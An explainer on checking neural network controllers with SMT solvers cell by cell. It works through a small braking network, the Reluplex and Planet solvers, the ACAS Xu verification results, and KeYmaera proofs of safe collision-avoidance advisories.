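# Checking neural network controllers with SMT solvers, one region of the state space at a time

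## What the solver is asked, and why the state space is divided

A neural network controller takes measurements of a situation, such as the distance to another vehicle and the closing speed, and returns an action such as braking or turning left. Its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the controller will do in a situation that its training did not cover. Formal verification attempts to prove that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. In one method, developed mainly for aircraft collision avoidance, researchers divide the range of possible situations into many small regions and write a safety condition for each. They then pass the regions one at a time to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula over numbers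 true. If the solver proves the condition in every region, the network meets it throughout the range.

A state is one combination of values of the variables that describe the situation, and the state space is the set of all such combinations. Even one variable, such as a distance between 1 and 3 metres, can take infinitely many values, so ordinary testing cannot check them all. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks only one input, while safety is a claim about every input that may occur. A million tests cover a million states, and the tester can only hope that the network behaves as expected in the states between them.

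### The test case: aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers developed most of the method on ACAS X, a family of systems that warn an aircraft of an impending collision and tell it how to get out of the way. ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS, the warning system that large commercial aircraft have carried for decades. An ACAS X system tracks the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, relative to its own aircraft, the ownship. At short intervals it issues an advisory, which may be "clear of conflict" (carry on) or an instruction such as "climb at least 1,500 ft/min". The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, define an NMAC as an intruder inside a cylinder around the ownship, 500 ft in radius and reaching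 100 ft above and below.

The designers of ACAS X first modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and each outcome carries a reward or a penalty. An optimisation procedure then computed a score for every advisory in a very large number of discrete states. The aircraft looks up its present state in the resulting table of scores. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, this table takes more than 2 GB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Certified avionics hardware has little storage, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) gives this as the reason researchers turned to neural networks. A network that has learned to reproduce the scores is a compressed copy of the table. Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks,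 with a combined size below 3 MB, that replaced the 2 GB table.

These networks copy early prototypes. Julian and colleagues built a much simplified system, VerticalCAS, which they say is not the ACAS Xa that commercial aircraft will use. But the certification problem is the same. A network only approximates its table, so the boundary in the state space between "climb" and "descend" may shift, and no one can list all the states in which the shift matters. Earlier certification work tested the ACAS X logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for a network, which is a continuous function and may behave incorrectly at inputs that no simulation covered.

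### How an SMT solver works

One half of an SMT solver takes a formula made of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and searches for a way to assign true or false to each statement that makes the whole formula true. With n statements there are 2^n assignments, so trying them all is impractical. The usual procedure is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It picks a value for one statement, works out which other values must follow, and goes back to change an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction and has no choices left to change, the formula has no solution. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the field in *Communications of the ACM*, such searches can handle hundreds of thousands of variables.

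The statements in an SMT formula are about numbers, though, and they can contradict each other in ways that a search over true and false cannot detect. DPLL(T) therefore combines the search with a second procedure that checks the arithmetic. T stands for the theory, in this case linear arithmetic, in which variables are multiplied by constants, added up and compared with a constant. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* has a small example. The formula requires that "a ≥ 3" is false and that at least one of "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" is true. The search treats the two inequalities as unrelated true-or-false variables and finds an assignment that makes the first false and the second true. The arithmetic procedure determines that no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and returns a clause that forbids the combination. The search runs again with the extra clause and finds no assignment. The loop must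 end because a formula's finitely many inequalities can produce only finitely many such clauses.

For linear arithmetic, the second procedure is usually a version of the simplex method, the standard technique of linear programming. The version in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) keeps a trial value for every variable, together with a lower and an upper bound. When a variable lies outside its bounds, the procedure looks for another variable it can change to bring the first one back. If none has room to move, the bounds that prevent the change contradict each other, and the procedure returns exactly these bounds to the search as an explanation. A short explanation rules out many combinations at once, and Dutertre and de Moura report dramatic gains from keeping explanations short. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* notes that their procedure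 became the core module for linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including the widely used Z3.

### From a network to a formula

A braking controller with two neurons is enough to show the translation. Let x be the gap to an obstacle, in whatever units, and let the network brake with strength

b(x) = ReLU(3 − x) − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU(z) is max(0, z), the most common activation function in the networks that researchers have checked in this way. The controller does not brake at gaps above 3, brakes harder as the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, and brakes at a constant strength of 2 when the gap is 1 or less. Suppose safety requires b(x) to be at least 1/x.

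The formula for the network has an input variable and an output variable for each ReLU. The linear equations u₁ = 3 − x and u₂ = 1 − x give the ReLU inputs, and a third linear equation, b = r₁ − r₂, gives the network's output. The first ReLU has two linear cases, either u₁ > 0 and r₁ = u₁, or u₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0. The second ReLU has the same two cases with u₂ and r₂. A number b satisfies the formula for a given x exactly when the network returns b at x.

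Larger networks go through the same translation. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) observe that everything in a network except its activation functions is a conjunction of linear formulas, and that every ReLU adds one "or". The translation works for any piecewise affine network, meaning one that is a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many regions of its input. Hard-tanh, which leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to −1 or 1, needs three cases, while ReLU needs two. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid are not piecewise affine, so the translation does not work for them. Kuper and colleagues report that attempts to verify networks with smooth activations have scaled far less well.

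If the network chooses among advisories, a few inequalities can express its choice. The ACAS Xu networks return five scores, one per advisory, and the lowest score determines the advisory. "The network advises clear of conflict" therefore becomes four linear inequalities, each stating that the clear-of-conflict score is no higher than one of the other scores.

The engineer must also encode the safety requirement, in negated form. The requirement is that the network's output satisfies a condition for every state in some set X, but a solver searches for a single assignment. The engineer therefore asks for a state in X at which the output violates the condition. Each such question is called a query. If a violating state exists, the solver returns *sat* along with that state, which is called a counterexample. If none exists, it returns *unsat*, which is the result the engineer hopes for because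 it means the condition holds throughout X.

### Why the state space is divided

For the braking network, the query would be whether there is a gap x between 1 and 3 at which b < 1/x. Multiplying out gives b·x < 1, which is not linear because it contains a product of two variables, and simplex handles only linear constraints. The same problem arises in every realistic case, because the laws of motion determine the border between safe and unsafe states. An aircraft that accelerates upwards at a constant rate follows a parabola, and the edges of the safe regions in the work of Julian and colleagues are pieces of such parabolas.

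Dividing the state space solves this, but it makes the condition stricter than necessary. Take a cell [p, q], which contains every point from p to q, and replace the curve 1/x on this cell by its largest value there. Since 1/x falls as x grows, that value is 1/p, at the left end. The new condition, b ≥ 1/p for all x in [p, q], compares a variable with a constant. A network that meets it also meets the true requirement, because 1/p is at least 1/x everywhere in the cell, but a network that fails it may still meet the true requirement. Such a condition is called conservative. In *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, Genin describes the approach as the exhaustive evaluation of a conservative safety condition over a partition, which is a set of cells that do not overlap and leave no gaps. In the slides *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers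 for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues likewise replace the curved limits on safe acceleration with a constant on each square cell. The limits in their problem rise or fall steadily in each variable, so finding the constant was simple and took little computation. Julian and colleagues kept closer to the curves. They replaced each one with a chain of straight segments, always on the side that makes the unsafe region larger, then cut the enlarged region into slices with straight upper and lower edges and ran one query per slice.

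On the cell [1, 2], the condition requires b ≥ 1, so the query adds 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and b < 1 to the formula of the network. The solver may start by guessing u₁ ≤ 0. This would mean x ≥ 3, which contradicts x ≤ 2, so u₁ must be positive and r₁ = 3 − x. Guessing u₂ > 0 would mean x < 1, which contradicts x ≥ 1, so r₂ = 0. Then b = 3 − x, and b < 1 would require x > 2, which again contradicts x ≤ 2. The solver has no guesses left to change, so it returns unsat and the cell passes.

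In this run the solver did not have to split into cases for either ReLU, because on [1, 2] the quantity 3 − x is always positive and 1 − x never is, and a solver can establish both facts from the bounds on x alone. This is another reason to use small cells, and it matters more in real networks than in a network with two neurons. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs in each of the ACAS Xu networks. The smaller the cell, the less the input of each ReLU can vary inside it, and the more ReLUs are limited to a single case. A cell can still pass if some ReLUs have two possible cases. The cell [0.6, 1.3] contains the point x = 1, where the second ReLU switches, so the solver has to check both sides. For x below 1 the braking is 2, and from 1 upwards it is 3 − x, which is at least 1.7 in this cell. The condition requires 1/0.6, or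 about 1.67, so the cell passes after one split.

Designers sometimes get a similar benefit by dividing the network itself. The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a coarse value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its developers divided it this way for hardware reasons, but Kuper and colleagues found that this also made each network easier to verify.

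Each cell can also be checked independently, so any number of machines can share the work. Julian and colleagues ran 42,032 queries on Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, in 11 hours on nine threads, or roughly 8.5 seconds of thread time per query.

The word "grid" causes some confusion in this literature because it can mean a set of points or a set of cells. The ACAS X tables are grids of points, with scores stored at selected states and interpolated between them. Checking a network at the points of a grid is still testing, however fine the grid. For example, the braking network brakes hard enough at x = 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Adding three neurons that subtract 20 × (ReLU(x − 1.7) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.75) + ReLU(x − 1.8)) from the output leaves all four results unchanged, because this expression is zero everywhere except between 1.7 and 1.8. But at x = 1.75 the braking drops from 1.25 to 0.25, below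 the 0.57 needed for safety. A query on the cell [1, 2] covers every point in the cell, including the dip, so the solver would return sat.

### What a failing cell means

The table gives the outcome for the original braking network on four cells. (Neighbouring cells share an end point here, which does no harm.)

| Cell | Braking that the condition requires | Least braking in the cell | Solver's answer | True situation |
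|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 1 | 1 | unsat | safe throughout |
| [2, 2.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | unsat | safe throughout |
| [1, 2.5] | 1 | 0.5 | sat | safe throughout |
| [2.5, 3] | 0.4 | 0 | sat | unsafe above about 2.618 |

The third row covers the same states as the first two together, but its check fails. At x = 2.5 the network brakes with 0.5, which is more than the true requirement of 0.4. However, the condition for the coarse cell comes from the cell's left end and requires 1. The solver therefore returns a spurious counterexample, a state that violates the condition but meets the true requirement. Splitting the cell at x = 2 removes the problem without changing the network.

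*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a similar coarsening in a task where an agent must avoid falling into a pit. The method treats every cell that overlaps the pit as certain failure, even if part of the cell is solid ground. It also assumes that every state in a cell leads to the worst next state reachable from anywhere in that cell. Smaller cells reduce the amount of solid ground counted as failure, but the number of cells grows quickly with each added state variable.

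In the cell [2.5, 3], by contrast, the network really is unsafe. At x = 3 it does not brake at all, while safety requires braking of 0.333. But the solver can return any state that violates the condition b ≥ 0.4, which fails as soon as x exceeds 2.6. It may well return x = 2.605, where the braking is 0.395 and the true requirement is about 0.384. This counterexample is spurious too, even though the cell contains real violations at slightly larger x. It would therefore be a mistake to pass the cell because the returned state is harmless.

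There are two better ways to handle such a cell. One is to run a second query that uses a lower bound on the required braking instead of an upper bound. The true requirement on [2.5, 3] is never below 1/3, so any state with b < 1/3 is a real violation. This query is also sat, because every x above 2.667 in the cell has b < 1/3. The other way is to split the cell. The cell [2.5, 2.6] passes, because the least braking there is exactly the 0.4 that the condition requires. On [2.6, 3] the requirement drops to 0.385 and the condition fails only from about 2.615 upwards, so the interval that can contain a spurious counterexample shrinks from 0.018 to less than 0.003.

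A checker is *sound* if it never passes a network that violates the condition, and *complete* if it never reports a violation that does not exist. Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex algorithm is both. Many faster methods are sound but not complete. The simplest of them pushes intervals through the network layer by layer without tracking how the parts depend on each other. On [0.6, 1.3] it bounds ReLU(3 − x) between 1.7 and 2.4 and ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 0.4, which shows only that b is at least 1.3. The condition requires 1.67, so the method cannot decide a cell that an SMT solver passes. But a solver's completeness applies only to the formula it receives. If a complete solver checks conservative conditions, the procedure as a whole is sound but incomplete. Unsat on a cell proves safety there, provided that someone has shown separately that the condition implies safety, and sat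 proves only that the condition fails.

Splitting cannot always prove every safe state. The braking network stops being safe at x = (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, where its braking equals the true requirement. Any cell that ends at this point starts a little to the left, where 1/x is slightly larger, so the condition requires slightly more braking than the network delivers at the right end, and the cell fails. However small the cells, a sliver of safe states next to the border stays unproved. If a network's braking instead exceeds the true requirement by at least m at every gap from 1 upwards, every cell of width m in that range passes, because 1/x changes by no more than m across such a cell.

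## The first solvers built for neural networks, 2010 to 2017

The translation into linear cases needs a piecewise affine network, but in 2010 a common activation function was the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella covered this curve with a row of boxes, each p wide and p/4 high, and allowed a neuron to output any value in the box above its input. Boxes of this height are tall enough because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over a width of p. The boxed network allows every output the real network can produce, so a safety proof for the boxed network also holds for the real one. Counterexamples can be spurious, even if the safety condition is exact, because they may depend on an output that lies in a box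 but not on the curve.

Their program used HySAT, a solver for mixed logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for an input that drives the boxed network's output out of a permitted range. If HySAT returned unsat, the network was safe. If it returned sat, the program ran the real network on the input that HySAT had found. If the real network's output also left the range, the violation was genuine and the program stopped. Otherwise the program divided p by 1.1, which made the boxes slightly smaller, and repeated the search.

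The test network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. It had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The positions in all 141 training examples lay between −0.35 and 0.35 m, and the network was never supposed to predict a position outside that range. Its typical error was only 2.4 cm, but the program found joint angles for which the network predicted a position beyond ±0.55 m. The tightest range that Pulina and Tacchella could prove was ±0.575 m.

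Smaller boxes made the proofs much slower. For a network with three hidden neurons, proving the easy range of ±0.65 m took HySAT 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

The spurious counterexamples were useful as training data. Pulina and Tacchella took two of them, computed the correct hand positions with a simulator, and retrained the network with these examples added. The provable range shrank to ±0.355 m, almost the intended one. Networks that received a random extra example in the second round did no better than ±0.4 m. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for this, and they also saw cases where adding one more training example made a previously provable range unprovable.

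### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

ReLU networks need no boxes, because their formula is exact. General-purpose solvers still failed on them. Their simplex half can do nothing with a ReLU until the search half has chosen one of its two cases, and Katz and colleagues observed that solvers really do get lost in the 2^n combinations. (They also proved the problem NP-complete, so some exponential cases are to be expected from any method.)

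"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) compared solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, using eight easy queries. Each query asked whether one output could reach a given value, and the correct answer was always yes. Each solver had four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, while Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it solved the three without splitting into cases but had to split on the rest. Reluplex, the solver introduced in the paper, answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

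Reluplex extends simplex. Simplex keeps its equations in a table, where each row expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic variables. Simplex can change a non-basic variable directly, and the values of the basic variables then follow from their rows. To correct a basic variable, simplex first has to swap it with a non-basic one, a step called a pivot.

For each ReLU, Reluplex has one variable for the input, u, and another for the output, r. The table contains only the linear equations, so nothing in it forces r to equal max(0, u). Ordinary simplex lets variables be outside their bounds temporarily, and Reluplex also lets r differ from max(0, u) temporarily. It first brings all variables within their bounds, then looks for a ReLU where r differs from max(0, u) and changes one of the two variables to fit the other. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, Reluplex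 goes back to fixing bounds.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two ReLUs. In the notation of the braking example, u₁ = x, u₂ = −x and y = r₁ + r₂. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. The answer is obviously yes, since y = x for these inputs, but the solver has to find a solution by adjusting values.

| Step | x | u₁ | r₁ | u₂ | r₂ | y | Still wrong |
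|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from r₁ + r₂ |
| Raise r₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r₁ differs from max(0, u₁) |
| Raise u₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u₁ differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | u₂ differs from −x |
| Lower u₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

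(In the actual table, each equation has a helper variable that measures how far the equation is from holding. Both of its bounds are zero, so a broken equation appears as another variable out of bounds.) The solver returns sat with x = 0.5 without having to choose a case for either ReLU.

The third row involved some luck. To make r₁ + r₂ equal 0.5, the solver could have raised r₂ instead. Then u₂ would have to be 0.5 and x −0.5, which is not allowed. Setting r₂ back to 0 breaks the sum again, and the solver could keep repeating these steps. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits that ReLU into its two cases when the count reaches five, a number that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Here, splitting the second ReLU would end the loop. If u₂ is at least 0, then x can only be 0 and the output is 0, which is too small. If u₂ is at most 0, then r₂ is 0 and r₁ must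 supply the whole output, as in the table.

The solver also uses the equations to narrow the bounds on each variable, which can leave a ReLU with a single case. In practice, after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often left only one case for each of the others. If the bounds on a variable contradict each other, the solver works out which split caused the contradiction and goes straight back to it. For example, if a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but comes from the fifth, the solver can drop the last three without exploring their other cases.

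The proof that Reluplex is sound and complete covers the algorithm but not the program, which used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Rounding errors could in principle produce a wrong answer, so the program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the table when the error exceeded 10^(−6). Katz and colleagues say this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

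### Ten requirements for ACAS Xu

The five ACAS Xu advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side, at 1.5° and 3° per second. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine times until loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes as inputs the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements by hand and tested each on the networks it applied to. The times below are totals over all the networks for which the solver gave an answer.

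| Requirement | Region of inputs | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Intruder beyond 55,947 ft and flying at 60 ft/s or less, ownship at 1,145 ft/s or more | Holds in 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 h |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Same as above | Holds in 1 network, fails in 35 | 23 h |
| Never "clear of conflict" | Fast intruder head-on at 1,500 to 1,800 ft | Holds in 42 networks | 7.8 h |
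| Never "clear of conflict" | Slower intruder straight ahead on the same heading, at 1,500 to 1,800 ft | Holds in 42 networks | 3.5 h |
| "Strong right" | Intruder approaching from the left at 250 to 400 ft | Holds in the 1 network tested | 5.4 h |
| "Clear of conflict" | Intruder at 12,000 to 62,000 ft, well off the nose, on a nearly opposite heading | Holds in the 1 network tested | 50 h |
| Never a strong turn | All distances, directions, headings and speeds, with 100 s until loss of vertical separation | Timeout on the 1 network tested | none given |
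| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left", after an earlier "weak left" | Intruder behind on the right, on nearly the same heading, with 100 s until loss of vertical separation | Fails in the 1 network tested | 11 h |
| "Strong left", even after an earlier "weak right" | Slow intruder ahead on the right at 2,000 to 7,000 ft | Holds in the 1 network tested | 28 h |
| "Clear of conflict" | Fast intruder to the left or behind at 36,000 to 60,760 ft | Holds in the 1 network tested | 5.5 h |

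Across 171 combinations of a network and a requirement, Reluplex proved the requirement in 130, refuted it in 36 and left 5 undecided. The answered queries took about ten days of computing in total. For each requirement, the searches reached a depth of at most about 70 nested splits on average, although each network has 300 ReLUs.

In 35 of the 36 failures, a network gave "clear of conflict" the worst score for a distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and the aircraft was already turning in all 35 cases. So the fault was in the requirement. The remaining failure, where the previous advisory was "weak left", was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

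Larger regions took much longer to check, though the comparison is rough because the requirements differed. The head-on region takes up about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs, and checking a network there took 11 minutes on average. The region with the distant, slow intruder takes up about one part in 5,000. There the solver needed 2.7 hours per proved network to prove the limit on the score, and it failed on four networks. The one query over the full range timed out.

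In another set of tests, Katz and colleagues kept the network and the requirement fixed and varied only the size of the region. They checked whether the advisory stays the same in a box around a point in the input space, where each input may change by up to δ. For one of the five points, the advisory stayed the same at every δ tested, but the time needed to prove it rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1.

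Dividing a region does not necessarily save work overall. With five inputs, one box with δ = 0.1 divides into 32 boxes with δ = 0.05. If each took as long as the one in the test, the total would be about 42,600 seconds, nearly three times as long as the single large query. But 32 machines working in parallel could finish in 22 minutes instead of four hours, and a timeout on one small box would not affect the results for the other 31.

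Reluplex is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers switched to newer verifiers such as Marabou, which *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020) already built on.

### Planet: approximate first, then search

Planet, the solver Ehlers introduced in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), builds a linear approximation of the whole network before it begins its search. If the input u of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, its output r is at least 0, at least u, and at most h(u − l)/(h − l). These three inequalities enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. In the braking network, the input of the second ReLU lies between −0.3 and 0.4 on the cell [0.6, 1.3], and the triangle gives a braking strength of at least 1.7. The condition requires 1.67, so the cell passes without any split, whereas plain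 intervals gave a lower bound of only 1.3. If the approximation does not settle a query, Planet's search half chooses cases for the ReLUs one by one, and each choice makes the approximation more exact. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Planet's approximation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that Planet has no rule of its own for choosing which ReLU to split first.

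Planet also handled max-pooling neurons, which pass on the largest of several inputs and are common in image networks. On 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles, Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical. When Ehlers added his linear approximation to their input, both became much faster, and Gurobi became faster than Planet in most cases. The approximation seems to have mattered more than Planet's specialised search. On a digit recogniser with 1,341 nodes, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image of a "3" by up to 8% could not make the network read it as a "4", but with 12% it had no answer after four hours.

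### A finite search around an image

Both solvers encode the whole network in one formula, and image classifiers can have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that instead searches the surroundings of a single image in finite steps. The user specifies a region around the image in which the classification should not change, and a set of manipulations, each raising or lowering some pixel values by a fixed amount. The program starts at the image and tries every sequence of manipulations, stopping each one when it leaves the region. It can also do this with the values inside the network, layer by layer, using the solver Z3 to choose steps in each deeper layer that are fine enough to reproduce those in the layer before. If no point it reaches has a different class, the program reports the image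 as safe for that region and those manipulations.

Huang and colleagues prove that this finite search covers the whole region if all the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be broken into two smaller ones with a point between them whose class differs from the classes at both ends. Under this assumption, any change of class along a step is visible at one of its ends. Stored images have a natural smallest step because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the distance to an aircraft has no such step. Even for images, Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, and for large networks they refine the steps only to a chosen precision.

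In their own first example, a network with two inputs had to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. The search tried a point and its eight neighbours on a square grid, found the same class at all nine and reported the region safe, although the class does change inside it. The program found a point with the other class only when it continued in the first hidden layer, where the steps were finer. Tests 0.5 apart missed the dip in the braking network in the same way, but a query on the whole cell would catch it.

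Katz and colleagues objected at the time that a negative result from a discretised search holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. Huang and colleagues replied that the benefits of handling continuous regions directly were not yet clear, and that a solver that had handled 300 ReLUs might never scale to their digit network, which has 630,016. They ran their program on VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but it examined only a small part of the possible changes. It reported one photograph of a street sign as safe after allowing 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer to change.

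Later work gave the assumption a firmer basis. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), minimal manipulations can be guaranteed if the network has a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast its output can change. Tests at points that are close enough together then give information about the space between them, and the larger the constant, the closer the points must be. The output of the braking network with the dip changes by up to 21 per unit of distance, so tests 0.5 apart would rule out almost nothing.

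### What the ACAS Xu proofs did not cover

For a controller with a few continuous inputs, Reluplex offered the stronger guarantee because its proofs covered every state in a region. But nobody had shown that an aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid a collision. The ten requirements describe what an engineer would expect a sensible system to advise in certain situations. They leave most of the input space unchecked, and each concerns a single decision, though whether aircraft collide depends on many decisions in a row.

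All 42 networks met the head-on requirement, for example, which means they never advise "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is straight ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 ft. In that region the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn available changes the ownship's heading by less than 3° in that time. If the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, no advisory the network can give will keep them 500 ft apart. A network could pass this check even if it advised "clear of conflict" until the intruder was 1,801 ft away.

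A proof of collision avoidance must start with the aircraft farther apart, while a turn or a climb can still help, and its conditions must be based on how aircraft move. Jeannin and others had already used the equations of motion to look for states in which the ACAS X lookup table cannot lead to a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that analysis with their solver to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

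## Turning flight dynamics into conditions a solver can check, 2015 to 2019

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which gives only vertical advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 ft/min". The system's lookup table splits a five-dimensional state space into 29,212,664 regions, far too many to combine with the equations of flight in a single proof. They therefore left the table out of the proof. They worked out the positions from which an advisory, if the pilot follows it, rules out a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and then looked up what the table advises in those positions. The proof does not depend on how the system chooses its advisories, so it also applies when a neural network replaces the table.

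### Where a single advisory is safe

A climb advisory sets a target vertical speed V, and the pilot has to accelerate towards it at a rate of at least a. Suppose the aircraft has vertical speed v when the advisory comes, and the pilot responds at once with exactly the acceleration a. After t seconds the height of the aircraft above its starting point is

v·t + (a/2)·t² as long as t is less than (V − v)/a,

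V·t − (V − v)²/(2a) from then on.

The aircraft follows a parabola until it reaches the target vertical speed, then a straight line. For example, an aircraft in level flight that receives "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" has a target of 25 ft/s and a required acceleration of g/4, or about 8.04 ft/s², so it reaches the target after 3.1 seconds. After 10 seconds it is 211 ft above its starting altitude, about 39 ft less than if it had climbed at full speed from the start. An NMAC needs less than 100 ft of vertical separation, so a level intruder within 500 ft horizontally at that moment is in danger if it is between about 111 and 311 ft above that starting altitude.

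An intruder at 350 ft is not safe either, because the advisory sets only a minimum climb rate, and a pilot who climbs faster may run into it. The only intruders that are certainly safe at that moment are those below 111 ft. Jeannin and colleagues therefore define the safe region of a climb advisory to contain an intruder if, at every future moment, the intruder is either outside the horizontal range or more than 100 ft below the slowest permitted climb. For a descend advisory, the intruder must instead be outside the horizontal range or more than 100 ft above the slowest permitted descent.

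The region depends heavily on the aircraft's initial vertical speed. If the aircraft is sinking at 30 ft/s when it receives the same advisory, it sinks another 56 ft over 3.7 seconds before it begins to climb. An intruder 120 ft below it is then in danger, but would be safe if the aircraft were flying level.

The proof uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A theorem prover checks every step of a proof mechanically, though people still have to supply much of the argument. In each round of the model's loop, the collision avoidance system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move for some time according to their differential equations. The theorem is that if the intruder starts in the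 safe region of the first advisory, these choices never lead to an NMAC, however many times the loop repeats. The accelerations, speeds and dimensions are symbols in the theorem, so it remains valid if a later version of ACAS X changes their values.

The first formula refers to every future moment, which is convenient for a proof but not for checking billions of states. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second formula that gives the border of the region directly, and proved the two equivalent. Seen from the side, the NMAC cylinder is a rectangle that moves with the aircraft, and different corners trace different pieces of the border. Deriving the second formula by hand took some geometric insight. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* later described how to generate such formulas automatically for any convex polygon on a known path. The first theorem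 also became a test case for other proof methods, most recently in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026).

Another proof extends the result from head-on encounters to other angles. If the aircraft would pass each other at a horizontal distance of 300 ft, for example, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a cylinder of radius √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft. The extension still assumes that neither aircraft turns or changes horizontal speed, and that the intruder keeps its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions weaken the guarantee. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later replaced the hybrid system with a game in which several actors can make independent decisions.

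The model must also allow for the pilot's response time, which the ACAS X specification puts at up to 5 seconds for a first advisory. In the worst case, the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction for all 5 seconds. If that acceleration is limited to g/2, an aircraft in level flight could be 201 ft lower and sinking at 80 ft/s before it begins to climb, so the safe region is smaller. "Clear of conflict" sets no target speed, so the model permits it only if some other advisory would still be safe after the pilot's delay plus the wait for the system's next decision.

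The 2015 comparison covered 4,461,600 states from the ACAS X table, all head-on encounters in which the system had not yet issued an advisory. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's advisory did not meet the condition for an immediate response. The intruder was already too close for any advisory to help in 11,524 of these states, but a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

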